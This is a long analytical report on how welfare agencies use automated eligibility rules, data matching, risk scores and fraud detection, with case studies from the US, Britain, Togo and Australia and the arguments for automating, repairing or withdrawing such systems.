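# Automated Decisions and Surveillance in Public Welfare, and the Case for Withdrawing Them

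## How welfare agencies use automated decisions

Welfare agencies in most rich countries use software to work out who qualifies for a public benefit, how much they should get, whose claim needs review and who has to pay money back. An automated decision is a decision about a person's benefit, debt or care that software makes, or settles in practice before any official considers the case. For example, if an official signs a letter without checking the figure a program put in it, the program has in effect made the decision. A claimant is anyone who applies for or receives a public benefit or publicly funded care.

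Many of these benefits are means-tested, which means that only people whose income and savings fall below a set limit can get them. The agency has to collect details of each claimant's earnings, savings and household, and collect them again whenever one of them changes, whereas a flat pension for everyone over a certain age requires little more than a date of birth. Means-tested schemes are therefore especially prone to wide surveillance, as Zajko (2023) points out in *Automated Government Benefits and Welfare Surveillance*. They can also be very large. In 2023, the Supplemental Nutrition Assistance Program (SNAP) provided food assistance to about 42 million Americans a month, or one in eight, according to *Code and Consequences* (Gilman, 2026), a law-review article on fraud detection. The average benefit was about $188 a month per person.

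### One claim from start to finish

A family that wants SNAP has to apply for it, with a form, some documents and an interview. Eligible people drop out at each step of claims like this because they miss a deadline, lose a document or misread a rule, according to *Can We Automate the Safety Net?*, an essay in Don Moynihan's newsletter. Software is involved from the first step, the application form. US states run integrated systems that take applications for several means-tested programmes through one process, the Digital Government Hub explains.

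To assess the application, an official next interviews the applicant and verifies the answers. Gilman writes that this verification is typically an automated comparison with other records. A program can then apply the income limits and calculate the benefit. The OECD's *Leveraging technology and data advances to improve social programme coverage* describes some agencies in its member countries, most of them rich, that go further and link their databases to assess eligibility automatically, adjust benefits and in some cases enrol people.

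SNAP money arrives on an electronic card. In Britain, Universal Credit, the main benefit for people of working age, adjusts each month's payment using earnings data that employers send to the tax authority. *Surveillance, Discretion and Governance in Automated Welfare* notes that this is convenient for claimants, who need not send new evidence every time their income changes. It also notes that a claimant whose employer reported the wrong figure can produce a payslip and still wait weeks for the right amount.

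Claimants must report changes in income and reapply periodically, and much of the selection of who receives benefits happens at renewal. Indiana automated its welfare offices under a contract it signed in 2006. *Certification and Recertification in Welfare Programs* studied the result and found that the people who lost benefits at renewal were needier than the people the system deterred from enrolling.

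Agencies also check claims they are already paying. SNAP rules require each state to audit a representative sample of cases, and federal officials re-examine some of them. Agencies run targeted checks too, using software to search the caseload for discrepancies or suspicious patterns. The error rate for claimants in general can be estimated from the representative sample but not from targeted checks, which focus on cases where someone already expects errors.

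If a check finds that a SNAP claimant was overpaid, the claimant has to repay the money even if the agency made the mistake, although waivers exist for hardship. Software can calculate the debt, send the demand and sometimes collect the money. MiDAS, which Michigan's unemployment agency launched in 2013, could stop benefits, take money from wages and seize tax refunds with no official involved. Australia's Robodebt scheme also used software to raise debts, which it calculated from averaged annual income.

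The last stage is appeal. In *Goldberg v. Kelly* (1970), the Supreme Court ruled that American welfare claimants have a constitutional right to a hearing before the government cuts their benefits. People still run these hearings. Gilman objects that a hearing deals with one claimant, while a software fault may affect thousands, and that a claimant who cannot learn how the software reached its result has little basis for challenging it.

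### Five kinds of system

In the simplest kind, software applies an eligibility rule, a condition written in law such as an income limit, to recorded facts. For example, a household may receive a given amount if its income is below the limit for its size. Staff could do the same sums by hand. German job centres use a program of this kind, ALLEGRO, for basic unemployment benefit. Well and colleagues found that it leaves officials broad freedom of judgement.

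Data matching compares different bodies' records on the same person to find discrepancies. The Office of Technology Assessment's *Electronic Record Systems and Individual Privacy* (1986), a study for the US Congress, describes the procedure. Technicians put two files into a common format and choose an identifier, usually the social security number, sometimes with the first letters of the surname. The program lists everyone who appears in both files or whose entries conflict, and each name on the list is called a "hit". Staff must then check by hand whether both records concern the same person and whether anything is wrong. In 1982, for instance, Massachusetts matched its welfare rolls against bank records to find claimants with too much in savings.

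A risk score is a number that estimates how likely a claimant is to have an irregular claim or some other outcome. Developers usually take old cases whose results they know, use a program to find which characteristics went with irregular claims, and apply the resulting weights to people now receiving benefits. Investigators start with the people who score highest. Between 2017 and 2021, the Dutch city of Rotterdam scored people on welfare with a model that used 315 variables.

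Needs-assessment algorithms calculate how many hours of care or how much funding a person gets, based on their health and abilities. A nurse or official might ask whether the claimant can wash or eat unaided, and a formula converts the answers into points and the points into an allowance. American states use such algorithms for home care under Medicaid, the public health insurance for people on low incomes, as Upturn's *Public Benefits* describes.

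Other tools track whether claimants meet their obligations. British job-seekers on Universal Credit had to use a government job-matching website where their advisers could check their activity. In American home care, an app on the carer's phone records visits, and Medicaid compares the log with the hours it pays for.

Of the five, only risk scores normally learn from data. Eligibility rules, matching programs and most tracking tools apply conditions that somebody wrote down. Needs-assessment formulas fall in between, because their designers often derive the questions and weights from studies of earlier clients and then keep them fixed. Zajko complains that officials and journalists call all of these "AI", including quite simple automation. Whether a tool learns from data or follows written rules affects how people can find its faults. A lawyer with a programmer's help can read a written rule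 in the code and compare it with the statute. A learned model can be faulty without any single line being wrong, so an auditor has to test its results instead.

Agencies also use these systems in sequence. The Office of Technology Assessment described how welfare programmes could use a statistical profile to choose which records to match, so that staff would have fewer useless matches to follow up.

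### Errors and what they cost

An adverse decision is one that refuses, cuts, suspends or reclaims a benefit, or finds fraud. Software that looks for irregular claims can make two kinds of error. A false positive is a claimant whom the system flags or accuses although nothing was wrong. A false negative is an irregular claim that the system misses. Setting a system to flag more claims generally reduces false negatives but increases false positives, so someone has to decide how to balance the two.

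The proportion of a system's flags that are false positives depends heavily on the base rate, the share of a population that has the thing being looked for. In an invented example, 200 of 10,000 claimants have an irregular claim, a base rate of 2 percent. A system catches 80 percent of them and wrongly flags 10 percent of everybody else. It flags 160 people correctly and 980 wrongly, so about six out of seven of the people flagged have done nothing wrong. At a base rate of 20 percent, about two in three of the same system's flags would be correct.

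It therefore matters whether a system is meant to detect fraud or improper payments in general. Gilman reports that 6.18 percent of SNAP money was overpaid in 2019 and 1.18 percent underpaid, and that most overpayments came from mistakes by claimants, officials or programmers working through complicated rules, rather than from fraud, which requires intent. Federal agencies have to track improper payments but do not work out what proportion of them is fraudulent, so the base rate of fraud, which many systems are said to detect, is usually unknown.

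Judging intent also requires discretion, the power the law gives an official to weigh circumstances where no rule fixes the answer. An official may have to decide, for example, whether a claimant who left out a week's wages lied or misunderstood the form. A matching program can find that two records differ, but not why. Virginia Eubanks, the political scientist who wrote *Automating Inequality* (2018), reported in Scientific American's *Algorithms Designed to Fight Poverty Can Actually Make It Worse* that Indiana's system could not tell an honest mistake or an office error from attempted fraud. A forgotten signature could count against an applicant as a sign of something to hide, as non-cooperation does in a criminal inquiry.

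An error harms a claimant far more than it harms the agency. A wrongly stopped SNAP payment of $188 is a month's food for the claimant, but a tiny fraction of the roughly $113 billion the programme spent in 2023. The people affected are by definition those with the least savings. The claimant must also get the error corrected, with documents that may be years old, while the agency has the records and the staff. Some damage lasts after the correction, and Michigan claimants told reporters that fraud findings had appeared in background checks when they looked for jobs.

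Agencies have no financial incentive to correct for this. Gilman notes that the federal government penalises states for overpaying SNAP benefits but not for underpaying them. An agency that stops a benefit by mistake also appears to save money until somebody appeals.

### From the poorhouse to the risk score

Officials investigated poor people long before they had computers. American poorhouses of the eighteenth and nineteenth centuries confined people who asked for help, made them work and recorded them in ledgers. In the 1870s the scientific charity movement set out to replace indiscriminate giving with aid based on investigation. Josephine Shaw Lowell, one of its leaders in New York, argued in 1884 that relief without prior moral investigation created poverty by encouraging idleness. The movement's investigators questioned neighbours, shopkeepers, doctors and clergy about each applicant.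 Casework, the method social workers still use, grew out of these investigations. Eubanks argues that the habit of using data to sort the deserving from the undeserving did too.

The modern American welfare state, which began with the New Deal in the 1930s, kept the inspections. In the 1950s and 1960s, as more Black families became eligible for cash assistance, some states raided the homes of single mothers at midnight to check whether a man lived there. Claimants' organisations won several Supreme Court cases against such rules between 1968 and 1970. But in *Wyman v. James* (1971) the Court upheld daytime home visits as a condition of aid. Justice Douglas, dissenting, asked whether the Court would have ruled the same way about a rich farmer paid not to grow crops.

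Computers arrived in the same years. Eubanks told Adler-Bell (2018), in *The High-Tech Poorhouse*, that states used them to cut the rolls in a backlash after courts stopped officials from turning families away at will. She points out that almost half of Americans below the poverty line received cash assistance around 1973 and about 30 percent a decade later. The timing fits, but it is impossible to tell from these figures how much of the fall was due to the computers and how much to the stricter rules they enforced. Her account may well be true, and so may that of the Office of Technology Assessment, which says computer matching spread because Congress and successive presidents wanted to cut waste. Government auditors had put erroneous payments in five welfare programmes at $867 million for 1978–79.

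A few states were matching welfare rolls against wage records by the early 1970s. In 1973 a federal panel, the Secretary's Advisory Committee on Automated Personal Data Systems, published a report whose foreword warned that the victims of oversimplified record-keeping by computer might be "some of our most disadvantaged citizens". The first big federal exercise, Project Match, began in 1977 and compared welfare rolls with 1.8 million civilians on the federal payroll. It had produced 26,334 hits when Time reported on it. By March 1978 officials had narrowed these to 7,100 possibly ineligible people, and they still had more information than they could follow up. After a bank match in 1982, Massachusetts sent termination notices too soon. About 160 people received them, and for more than 110 the match had rested on bad information, such as a wrong social security number or an account that held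 money in trust for a funeral. Congress tightened the controls with the Computer Matching and Privacy Protection Act of 1988, which the Congressional Research Service's *Computer Matching and Privacy Protection* summarises.

Welfare agencies were already using risk scoring in the 1970s, though it is usually thought to date from the 2000s. The welfare department of Washington, D.C. had to review every case twice a year but had staff for only a fifth of them. According to GAO's *Welfare Payment Reduced* (1979), federal auditors helped the department build formulas that scored each case on its likelihood of error. The department began using one in May 1977, and the GAO expected it to cut wrong payments by about $3.5 million in a year, nearly double the reduction possible under the old procedure. The traits in another "error-prone profile" from 1979 were earned income, home ownership, age 26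 to 40, recent separation, a bank account and an overdue review. When the Office of Technology Assessment asked federal agencies for tests or evaluations of their profiles, none of the 16 that used profiling could supply any.

After 2000, welfare agencies used more data and left less of the decision to officials. By the mid-2000s the Netherlands was comparing household water use with the number of people who claimed to live at an address. Rotterdam used 315 variables, compared with the half-dozen traits used in 1979. Zajko considers the modelling of patterns across so many variables new, along with the demand for more records that it creates. He regards suspicion of claimants, secrecy about methods, and penalties that fall on people already at the margins as familiar. Eubanks likewise calls the tools "more evolution than revolution". However, staff still read the files that the Washington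 score selected, while Michigan's system, which used fairly crude rules and no machine learning, turned discrepancies into fraud findings without human review.

Agencies have adopted newer kinds of AI more slowly than the publicity suggests. The OECD reported in 2025 that its members were cautious and used AI mostly to answer claimants' questions, automate back-office work and detect fraud. Its *Effective use of AI in Social Security* describes tools in Catalonia, Germany and Finland that support eligibility checks and process documents. An opinion article in CT Mirror (2026) describes a shift across the United States towards self-service portals, chatbots, automated eligibility tools and fraud analytics, much of it on systems that private vendors run.

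## The case for automating welfare decisions

Ministries, public auditors and some policy institutes point first to the money that agencies lose to fraud and error. They also argue that caseworkers are slow, and that two of them may decide the same file differently. If an agency checks every claim, or picks claims at random, most of the people it troubles will have done nothing wrong. Software that picks out the claims most likely to contain errors should save as much money while bothering fewer honest claimants. Weidinger (2026), in *The Feds Turn to Big Data to Fight Fraud*, a commentary for the American Enterprise Institute, wants government databases to share information across permanent programmes and the temporary ones that Congress creates in recessions.

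### Stolen identities and unreported wages

The largest fraud figure in the American debate comes from the pandemic. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programmes for Congress, estimated in *Unemployment Insurance* (2023) that fraud took between $100 billion and $135 billion of unemployment benefits from April 2020 to May 2023, or 11 to 15 percent of the total paid. GAO used a statistical sample and imputation, which fills gaps in the data with likely values. The Department of Labor replied that the model "likely overestimates the level of fraud", according to Government Executive's *Pandemic unemployment fraud as high as $135B, watchdog says* (2023), though it did not dispute that fraud was rampant at the start. An earlier GAO estimate, which GAO itself said to treat with caution, was just over $60 billion.

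Even the lower figures are enormous, and states recovered little of the money. They reported finding $5.3 billion in fraudulent payments, about a twentieth of GAO's lower estimate, and recovering $1.2 billion of it. They found $55.8 billion in overpayments of all kinds and recovered $6.8 billion. This is probably the best argument for automated checks at the start of a claim, since most money paid out wrongly is never recovered and no office can hire enough staff in a few weeks to read millions of new applications.

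But the total includes both identity theft and claimants' mistakes. In some of the pandemic fraud, criminals, sometimes working in rings, filed claims under other people's names. An agency can stop those payments by checking who is applying. Claimants' mistakes usually come later, when someone entitled to benefits reports a wage late or misunderstands a rule. Identity checks don't prevent these mistakes, and treating them as theft does a lot of harm. Weidinger cites the 36 percent improper payment rate of Pandemic Unemployment Assistance, the temporary federal scheme for people outside ordinary unemployment insurance. An improper payment can result from either problem, so an agency can't use that rate to decide which tool to buy.

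Britain's statistics separate the causes better. The Department for Work and Pensions (DWP) has a specialist team check a sample of claims each year. DWP's *Fraud and error in the benefit system* (2026) puts overpayments in the year to March 2026 at £9.9 billion, or 3.2 percent of spending. Fraud accounted for 2.2 percent of spending, claimants' errors for 0.6 percent and officials' errors for 0.4 percent. Recoveries brought the net loss down to £8.6 billion. In its *DWP Report on Accounts 2025-26* (2026), the National Audit Office, which audits the government's books, again qualified its opinion on the department's accounts because of fraud and error. At a hearing on the previous year's accounts, the chair noted that they were the 37th in a row to be qualified, according to the UK Parliament transcript.

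Most of the money overpaid was in Universal Credit, where overpayments came to 8.5 percent of spending, compared with 0.2 percent for the State Pension. Over £6 in every £10 of Universal Credit fraud came from undeclared earnings, partners and savings. These are mostly facts about genuine claimants that another database might hold, which is why data matching appeals to the department. However, DWP counts an overpayment as fraud if there is evidence or just a suspicion of fraudulent intent, and the claimant could reasonably have been expected to know the effect on their benefit. The 2.2 percent estimate therefore includes suspected cases, and it is a share of money rather than of people.

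Since 2024, the underpayment figure, £1.2 billion, has counted only officials' errors. DWP now publishes the money that claimants lose through their own mistakes separately, as "unfulfilled eligibility". The £9.9 billion overpayment figure includes errors by both claimants and officials, so the two figures are not directly comparable.

### Choosing which claims to review

The argument that targeted checks bother fewer people is partly arithmetic. DWP found an overpayment in 21 of every 100 Universal Credit claims. If officials reviewed 1,000 claims at random, they would expect to find about 210 overpayments and 790 people who owed nothing. If a model doubled the hit rate to 42 in 100, officials could find the same 210 overpayments with 500 reviews, and would review only 290 people who owed nothing.

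The doubling is hypothetical, and this report discusses the accuracy of deployed scores later. The arithmetic also assumes that the agency does fewer reviews once it can target them better. If it keeps doing 1,000 reviews, it finds 420 overpayments and still examines 580 people who owe nothing. DWP is expanding its reviews. Its main programme, the Targeted Case Review, checks whether Universal Credit claimants are getting the right amount. Welfare Benefits Unit's *Targeted Case Review* explains that officials may find a claimant is getting too much or too little, or may suspect fraud.

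In late 2026 DWP made two statements about AI that can seem to conflict. The Conservative MP Ben Spencer had asked how many claims AI models had referred for investigation since 2023, and with what results for different groups. On 22 October Lilian Greenwood answered for DWP, in *Social Security Benefits* (2026), that it does not use AI or machine learning to refer claims directly for fraud investigation, but she gave no breakdown by group. Four weeks later, IBTimes UK's *DWP Tests AI To Select Universal Credit Reviews* (2026) reported that DWP was testing a model to identify Universal Credit claims for review. DWP said staff would make all the decisions, while researchers warned that some claimants might be disadvantaged.

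Both statements can be true, because a review is not a fraud investigation and a model that helps to choose reviews does not refer anybody "directly". The distinction may not reassure claimants, since a review that the model helped to select can still uncover suspected fraud. In The Stack's *Don't worry about machine learning bias, DWP tells concerned MPs*, the department's most senior official, Peter Schofield, had earlier said that it had one machine-learning system in production, for Universal Credit advances, and was working on others for undeclared partners, self-employment and savings. He insisted that they would only guide decisions.

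### Automation that pays people

Critics of automated welfare often accept a second part of the case, that software can help people get benefits they are owed. Under US federal rules, for example, states must try to renew Medicaid coverage using records they already hold before they ask a claimant for documents. If wage data show that a family still qualifies, the coverage continues without the family having to return a form. American schools likewise enrol children for free meals automatically when their household already receives SNAP. In Indiana, the needier claimants were the ones who dropped out at renewal, which suggests how much automatic renewal could help.

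Agencies can search for underpayments with the same techniques they use for overpayments. Britain underpaid State Pensions by about £390 million in 2025–26, and the largest cause was gaps in National Insurance records. Many of the gaps go back to a scheme that protected the pensions of people who had stayed at home to care for others. DWP and the tax authority set up an exercise to find the people affected, but it relies on people in their sixties and older to respond to a letter inviting them to apply, which they may ignore. The NAO's *DWP's approach to innovation*, published in October 2026, also describes the department using AI to keep child maintenance payments going, and reports "indications of positive impact" across its experiments on customer service and productivity.

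Speed matters most in an emergency. Togo launched a cash programme called Novissi on 8 April 2020, about a month after its first Covid cases. Innovations for Poverty Action's *Togo's Novissi Cash Transfer* (2021) describes it as fully digital. People dialled in from a basic mobile phone, software checked their home region and occupation against the voter register, and the money arrived on the phone. About 510,000 people around the capital received payments in that first phase. At this stage, the software applied a short eligibility rule to a list the government already had, without using machine learning.

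There is experimental evidence that digital payments reach people and help them. *Can Digital Aid Deliver During Humanitarian Crises?* (2023) reports a trial in Afghanistan in which 99.75 percent of recipients could use the payments. They skipped meals on fewer days than the comparison group, by about half a day in the first survey round and about one day in the second. The trial did not test using a machine to choose whom to pay.

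### Phone records and poverty in Togo

In the next phase, Togo did use machine learning to choose recipients. The government wanted to reach poor people in the countryside, but it had no register of household incomes and its last census dated from 2011. Aiken, Bellue and colleagues (2022) describe the method they designed for this task in *Machine learning and phone data can improve targeting of humanitarian aid*.

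Researchers first used wealth estimates from satellite images to rank Togo's 397 cantons, its smallest administrative units, and the programme went to the poorest 100. The budget covered only 29 percent of the people there. To choose recipients, the researchers surveyed a sample of phone subscribers about their living standards, matched the answers to each person's calling records, and trained a model to predict poverty from phone use. The model then scored other subscribers, and the programme paid those with the lowest estimated wealth.

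The researchers tested the method on a phone survey of 8,915 people in the eligible areas. In the table below, the exclusion error is the share of the poorest 29 percent whom a method would wrongly leave out. The last column simulates a national programme using an in-person survey from 2018–19.

| Method of choosing recipients | Exclusion error, rural programme | Exclusion error, simulated national programme |
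|---|---|---|
| Machine learning on phone records | 53% | 50% |
| Everyone in the poorest prefectures | 61% | 55% |
| Everyone in the poorest cantons | 67% | 52% |
| Lowest spending on calls and texts | 68% | 60% |
| Informal workers (Novissi's original rule) | 78% | 76% |
| Poorest occupations | 59% | 48% |
| Random choice | 70% | 71% |
| Ten-question poverty scorecard | no data | 40% |
| Proxy means test from a full household survey | no data | 37% |

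A proxy means test estimates a household's living standard from things an interviewer can easily ask about or see, such as its size and possessions. The rural survey had no data on consumption, so the researchers had to use a test of this kind to identify the poor, which means the "true poor" in the first column are themselves an estimate. The test captured only about 48 percent of the variation in consumption.

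The phone model beat every other method Togo could have used in the rural programme, but it missed more than half of the people it was meant to identify. In the national simulation, paying farm workers did slightly better than the model, and a good household survey, which Togo did not have, would have done better still. When the model or the phone records were about 18 months old, precision fell by 10 to 14 percent, which nearly eliminated the model's advantage over choosing by area.

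Much of the exclusion happened before the model scored anybody. In rural Togo, 33 percent of women owned a phone, compared with 71 percent of men. Only about 40 percent of eligible people tried to register, and 28 percent of those who tried never succeeded. Aiken and colleagues found that the model did not wrongly exclude women more often than men, but they tested this on households whose phones they could match to calling records, so the comparison left out women without phones.

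*Estimating impact with surveys versus digital traces*, by Aiken, Bellue and colleagues, reports a later randomised trial of the Togo payments. Surveys showed that the money improved recipients' food security, mental health and view of their economic position. Predictions from phone data alone mostly failed to detect these benefits, even though phone records could roughly rank people by poverty.

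*Program Targeting with Machine Learning and Mobile Phone Data* (2022) tested a similar approach in Afghanistan, on a programme for the poorest families. The review *Poverty Mapping* (2026) reports that combining phone and survey data there produced a score of 0.78, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is a perfect ranking. The Togo model scored 0.70 in the rural programme. *Poverty Targeting with Imperfect Information* (2025) describes the gains from machine learning in poverty targeting as often modest and dependent on the setting.

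The most useful follow-up, *Scalable Targeting of Social Protection* (Aiken, Ashraf and colleagues, 2025), includes the cost of finding out who is poor. It compared phone data, proxy means tests and villagers' own rankings in Bangladesh, and checked the results against Togo. The proxy means test was the most accurate and the villagers' rankings the least, but the study's slides (Blumenstock, Aiken and colleagues) report that people were more satisfied with the villagers' rankings and thought them fairer.

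The more accurate household test also costs more, however. In Bangladesh it cost $1.25 per household, or $125,000 to screen 100,000 households, a small part of a $5 million budget. At a more typical $4 each, screening 207,000 households in Togo would have cost $828,000, about a sixth of the same budget. Phone data cost almost nothing per extra household, which made them the better choice in Togo, but in Bangladesh the household test was cheap enough to be worth using instead. The researchers estimate that phone-based selection would do the most good for up to 30 percent of countries' social assistance programmes. A programme with plenty of money for each household it must screen should pay for the household test.

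Togo began a larger scheme in December 2025, for 700,000 households. According to Togo First's *Togo Begins Nationwide Cash Transfer Scheme for 700,000 Vulnerable Households*, the national statistics institute and a development agency identified recipients from monetary and non-monetary indicators of poverty, and the money still goes out by mobile phone. The selection method sounds closer to the older household methods than to Novissi's phone scores.

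### Whether the savings need automatic refusals

Supporters of further automation must first show that the gains are real. Britain has committed to a target of saving £14.6 billion, before costs, through its work on fraud, error and debt by the end of 2030–31. The measures Greenwood listed alongside this target include up to 3,000 more counter-fraud staff, more case reviews, new legal powers and prosecutions. She did not attribute any share of the savings to machine learning.

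DWP has published a small result for one model. In a letter to MPs, Schofield (2025), in *DWP Public Accounts Committee Hearing*, wrote that the model for Universal Credit advances, which are early payments to new claimants, had directly saved less than £5 million in three years. It had flagged around 7,000 requests that officials then rejected. He argued that the department's wider controls had prevented much more fraud, but conceded that it has no random checks on advances from which to measure the fraud rate exactly. Schofield also corrected his evidence that case reviews had initially returned £7 for every £1 spent, to say that DWP had initially expected that return.

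The falling error rate is better evidence that something is working. In May 2026 the minister Andrew Western told Parliament that Universal Credit overpayments had dropped from 14.7 percent of spending in 2021–22 to 8.5 percent (Western, 2026). But the starting point was a pandemic peak, and DWP's statisticians did not find the latest year's fall statistically significant. More staff, the end of emergency conditions and better software could each explain part of the decline. Dunton (2026) reported in *DWP urged to target staff mistakes in fraud-and-error crackdown* that MPs on the Public Accounts Committee wanted more attention to officials' own mistakes. More broadly, the Science, Innovation and Technology Committee's *Rewiring the state* (2026) listed the government's supposed savings of £45 billion a year from digitisation under "hype".

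DWP could settle much of this with a fair test. It could use the model to select some claims for review, select others at random, and publish how much overpayment and underpayment each set of reviews uncovered, how much staff time each set took, and how many people in each had a correct claim.

Supporters must also show that the gains depend on letting software make adverse decisions. Most of the British evidence does not show this, because officials rejected the 7,000 advances and DWP says staff will decide the outcome of every review. Automatic renewal does not require automatic refusal either, because a program can approve the claims that the records plainly support and pass the rest to a person.

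Togo is a harder case for opponents of automated decisions. The programme could pay only 29 percent of people, so paying one person meant leaving out another, and nobody had time to interview the applicants. When emergency money is fixed, software may be needed to decide who is refused. SNAP and Universal Credit are different because the law entitles everyone who meets the conditions, so paying one family does not exclude another. The pandemic frauds are the nearest equivalent in a rich country, since an agency has to catch a stolen identity before it pays. Even there, software could hold a suspicious payment while an official checked who was applying, as long as the agency had enough officials to finish the check in days rather than months.

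## The case for repairing automated systems

Supporters of repair accept that automated systems have harmed many claimants, but they blame faults that agencies could have prevented: programmers misread the law, agencies skipped tests, letters gave no reasons, and nobody with the power to change a result reviewed it. Repair means keeping the system while improving its accuracy, fairness, transparency and oversight.

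### Notice and hearings when code decides

Much of the legal argument goes back to Citron's 2008 law-review article, *Technological Due Process*. One of her main examples was the Colorado Benefits Management System, which the state launched in September 2004 to decide claims for Medicaid, food stamps (now SNAP) and cash welfare. It made hundreds of thousands of wrong decisions. Programmers had changed more than 900 rules while turning them into code, and one mistake imposed illegal income and asset limits on breast cancer patients. About 2.9 percent of the state's food stamp decisions were wrong before the launch, and 7.4 percent were wrong in 2005, when the national rate was about 5.5 percent.

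American law normally separates making a rule from applying it. An agency that makes a rule usually has to publish a draft and take public comments, and an agency that applies a rule to a particular person has to notify that person and offer a hearing. A program with a mistranslated rule makes a new rule and applies it at the same time, and neither protection works properly.

Citron imagines a sixty-year-old woman in Colorado who loses her apartment, stays with her sister for two weeks and then lives on the street. Federal law treats her as homeless, which could increase her food stamps. An official enters her details into the system, including whether she is a "beggar", a question that no state or federal policy called for. The system classifies her as not homeless. She has no way to find out whether the official recorded the stay with her sister wrongly, the code wrongly excludes people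 who have stayed with relatives, or the "beggar" answer counted against her.

Due process is the constitutional guarantee of fair procedure before the government takes away something a person is entitled to. It requires the agency to notify the claimant of what it is deciding, on what evidence and by what process. Systems in California and Texas ended people's benefits with no advance notice. The Texas and Colorado systems kept no record of the facts and rules behind each step, so staff could not have given full reasons. Citron's remedy is an audit trail that records every rule the system applies, every fact it uses and who entered each fact.

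Even with a better notice, a claimant may face a hearing officer who assumes that the computer is right. Researchers call this tendency automation bias. Courts disqualify officers who have a personal connection to one side, but not those who trust a machine. Citron therefore wants agencies to train hearing officers about the bias and require them to explain in detail any reliance on the system's output.

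Case-by-case hearings also make it hard to justify paying to find a fault that affects everyone. Under *Mathews v. Eldridge* (1976), American courts decide how much procedure a claimant should get by weighing the claimant's interest and the errors that extra procedure would prevent against its cost to the government. In an invented example, an expert charges $50,000 to find a coding error that costs each of 10,000 claimants $600 a year. A court that looks at one claimant compares $50,000 with $600 and refuses to pay for the expert. But the error costs the claimants $6 million a year together, and once programmers correct the code, every later case benefits at almost no extra cost.

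Courts developed the test for procedures whose cost recurs with each case. A school that gives a full hearing to every pupil facing a short suspension, for instance, pays for each hearing. Citron argues that courts should instead count all the cases a program will decide.

She would also have vendors publish their source code, and have agencies run made-up cases through a system before launch and after every change in policy. Independent policy experts would design the cases and work out the right answers in advance. The contractors in Colorado and Texas did not test their systems adequately before launch. Such tests are better suited to software that applies eligibility rules than to risk scores, because the law determines whether a claimant is eligible but not how high their risk score should be.

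### Gilman's support-first programme

Gilman concentrates on fraud detection. She argues that agencies build their systems on a presumption that claimants cheat. She wants a "support-first" presumption instead and makes eight proposals.

Gilman's first proposal is to keep the word "fraud" out of a case until a human adjudicator has found that the claimant acted with intent. This would stop systems like Michigan's from treating a discrepancy as a crime. But people can presume intent too. Gilman cites a Colorado study of food stamp fraud hearings in which judges accepted very thin evidence, such as a signature on a sixteen-page application full of technical questions. Those hearings required "clear and convincing" evidence. Gilman asks only for a preponderance of the evidence, which means more likely than not, so her standard would protect claimants less than the one those judges failed to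 enforce.

Her second proposal, simpler eligibility rules and plainer forms, would prevent many of the honest mistakes that later look like fraud. It would also help eligible people who now give up on applying. Agencies could do this without new software.

Gilman's third proposal, "rules as code", would tackle the mistranslation that Citron found in Colorado. Governments would draft laws and regulations in a form that computers can execute, so programmers would no longer have to interpret them. Gilman cites an audit of one state's screening tool for five benefit programmes, which found major coding errors that broke the law. But benefit law is hard to draft this way because it is full of exceptions. Citron writes that the food stamp law of the time limited unemployed adults without children to three months of benefits, with six exceptions that referred to further exceptions. She also reports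 that technology specialists in Massachusetts talked officials out of benefit policies that would have been expensive to automate. Drafting laws for computers could increase the pressure to drop such policies, and claimants with unusual circumstances would probably lose most.

Fourth, agencies would have to test fraud detection software before using it, to find faults before they affect claimants. Gilman acknowledges that this is difficult, because fraud is rare, which gives a model few examples to learn from, and an unusual payment is not necessarily wrong. She wants the tests to count underpayments as well as overpayments. A serious test can also lead to withdrawal, as when Amsterdam dropped a fraud model after a pilot.

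The fifth proposal is to publish error data. Agencies and vendors would report how many people they accused, on what grounds, how many accusations were false, and how the results differed by race, age, sex and disability. Vendors would pay a penalty for accusations without merit. At present an agency can keep paying for a system without anyone outside it knowing whether the system works. When the Social Security Administration added AI fraud checks to phone claims, it delayed those claims and found two out of 110,000 that were probably fraudulent. It later dropped the delay but kept the checks.

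Gilman would use appeals to measure accuracy for different groups, but this would miss everyone who was wrongly accused and never appealed. Having staff fully check a random sample of flagged cases would give a fairer figure.

Sixth, she wants binding legal standards on accuracy, discrimination, privacy and security that claimants could enforce themselves. Lawsuits have often compensated people years after the harm, without improving the design of the next system. Agencies would also write the standards into their contracts, so they could cancel a bad system without paying a penalty.

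The seventh proposal is to involve claimants in design and testing, because designers often misunderstand how poor people live. Some unemployment agencies treat a large number of applications from one household as a warning sign. But several generations of a family may live together, and people without a home may all give the address of the same shelter.

Finally, a person would decide every case of possible overpayment, even when software had flagged it. This would prevent a repeat of systems that found claimants at fault with no staff involved. Gilman warns that officials may defer to the software, or follow it mainly when it confirms what they already believe, so the benefit of human review would depend on how well officials do it.

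Repair also depends on having enough officials, and many governments automated to employ fewer of them. Citron notes that Texas expected its system to let it cut 60 percent of its eligibility workers within two years, and that Florida cut its benefits department's workforce by 43 percent after automating. An agency that adopted all eight of Gilman's proposals would have to hire many of those people back and might lose most of the savings.

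### Australia after Robodebt

Australia has had longer than most countries to make repairs of this kind. Its Robodebt scheme issued welfare debts to hundreds of thousands of people, and a Royal Commission, the country's most powerful form of public inquiry, reported on it in July 2023. According to IDM's *Robodebt report highlights automation risk*, the commission found that removing people from the process was a key factor in the harm.

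Two of its 57 recommendations, reproduced in a summary published by the Australian Parliament (Hamilton, 2023), dealt with automated decisions in general. Recommendation 17.1 was that the government should consider a consistent legal framework for automation in its services. People affected by an automated decision would have a clear way to seek review, departments would explain the process in plain language on their websites, and independent experts could examine the business rules and algorithms. Recommendation 17.2 was that the government should consider giving a new or existing body the power to monitor and audit automated decisions, including for fairness, bias and ease of use. Because both recommendations use the words "should consider", a government can accept them without promising to act by a particular date.

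The government accepted the recommendations in November 2023, in full or in principle. The law firm Hall & Wilcox's *Automated decision-making* describes a commitment to advance legislative reform, while iTnews' *Gov considers automated decision-making laws* reported only that ministers would consider a legal framework and an auditing agency. A public consultation ran from November 2024 to January 2025 and drew more than 40 submissions. In August 2025 the Attorney-General's Department added to its *Automated Decision-Making Reform* (2024) page that it would use the responses in its work on recommendation 17.1. In July 2026 the government announced that it would develop a framework for federal agencies' use of automated decision-making (Pollock, 2026, *Govt to develop framework regulating the use of ADM within federal agencies*). By September, more than three years after the Royal Commission,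 there was still no such law.

The federal government has a policy on its own use of AI, and the latest version, from December 2025, contains some mandatory requirements. But as the independent MP Kate Chaney (2026) points out in *Fairer and Faster Government Decisions*, the policy leaves out automation that doesn't use AI. Robodebt did not use AI, so the policy would not have applied to it.

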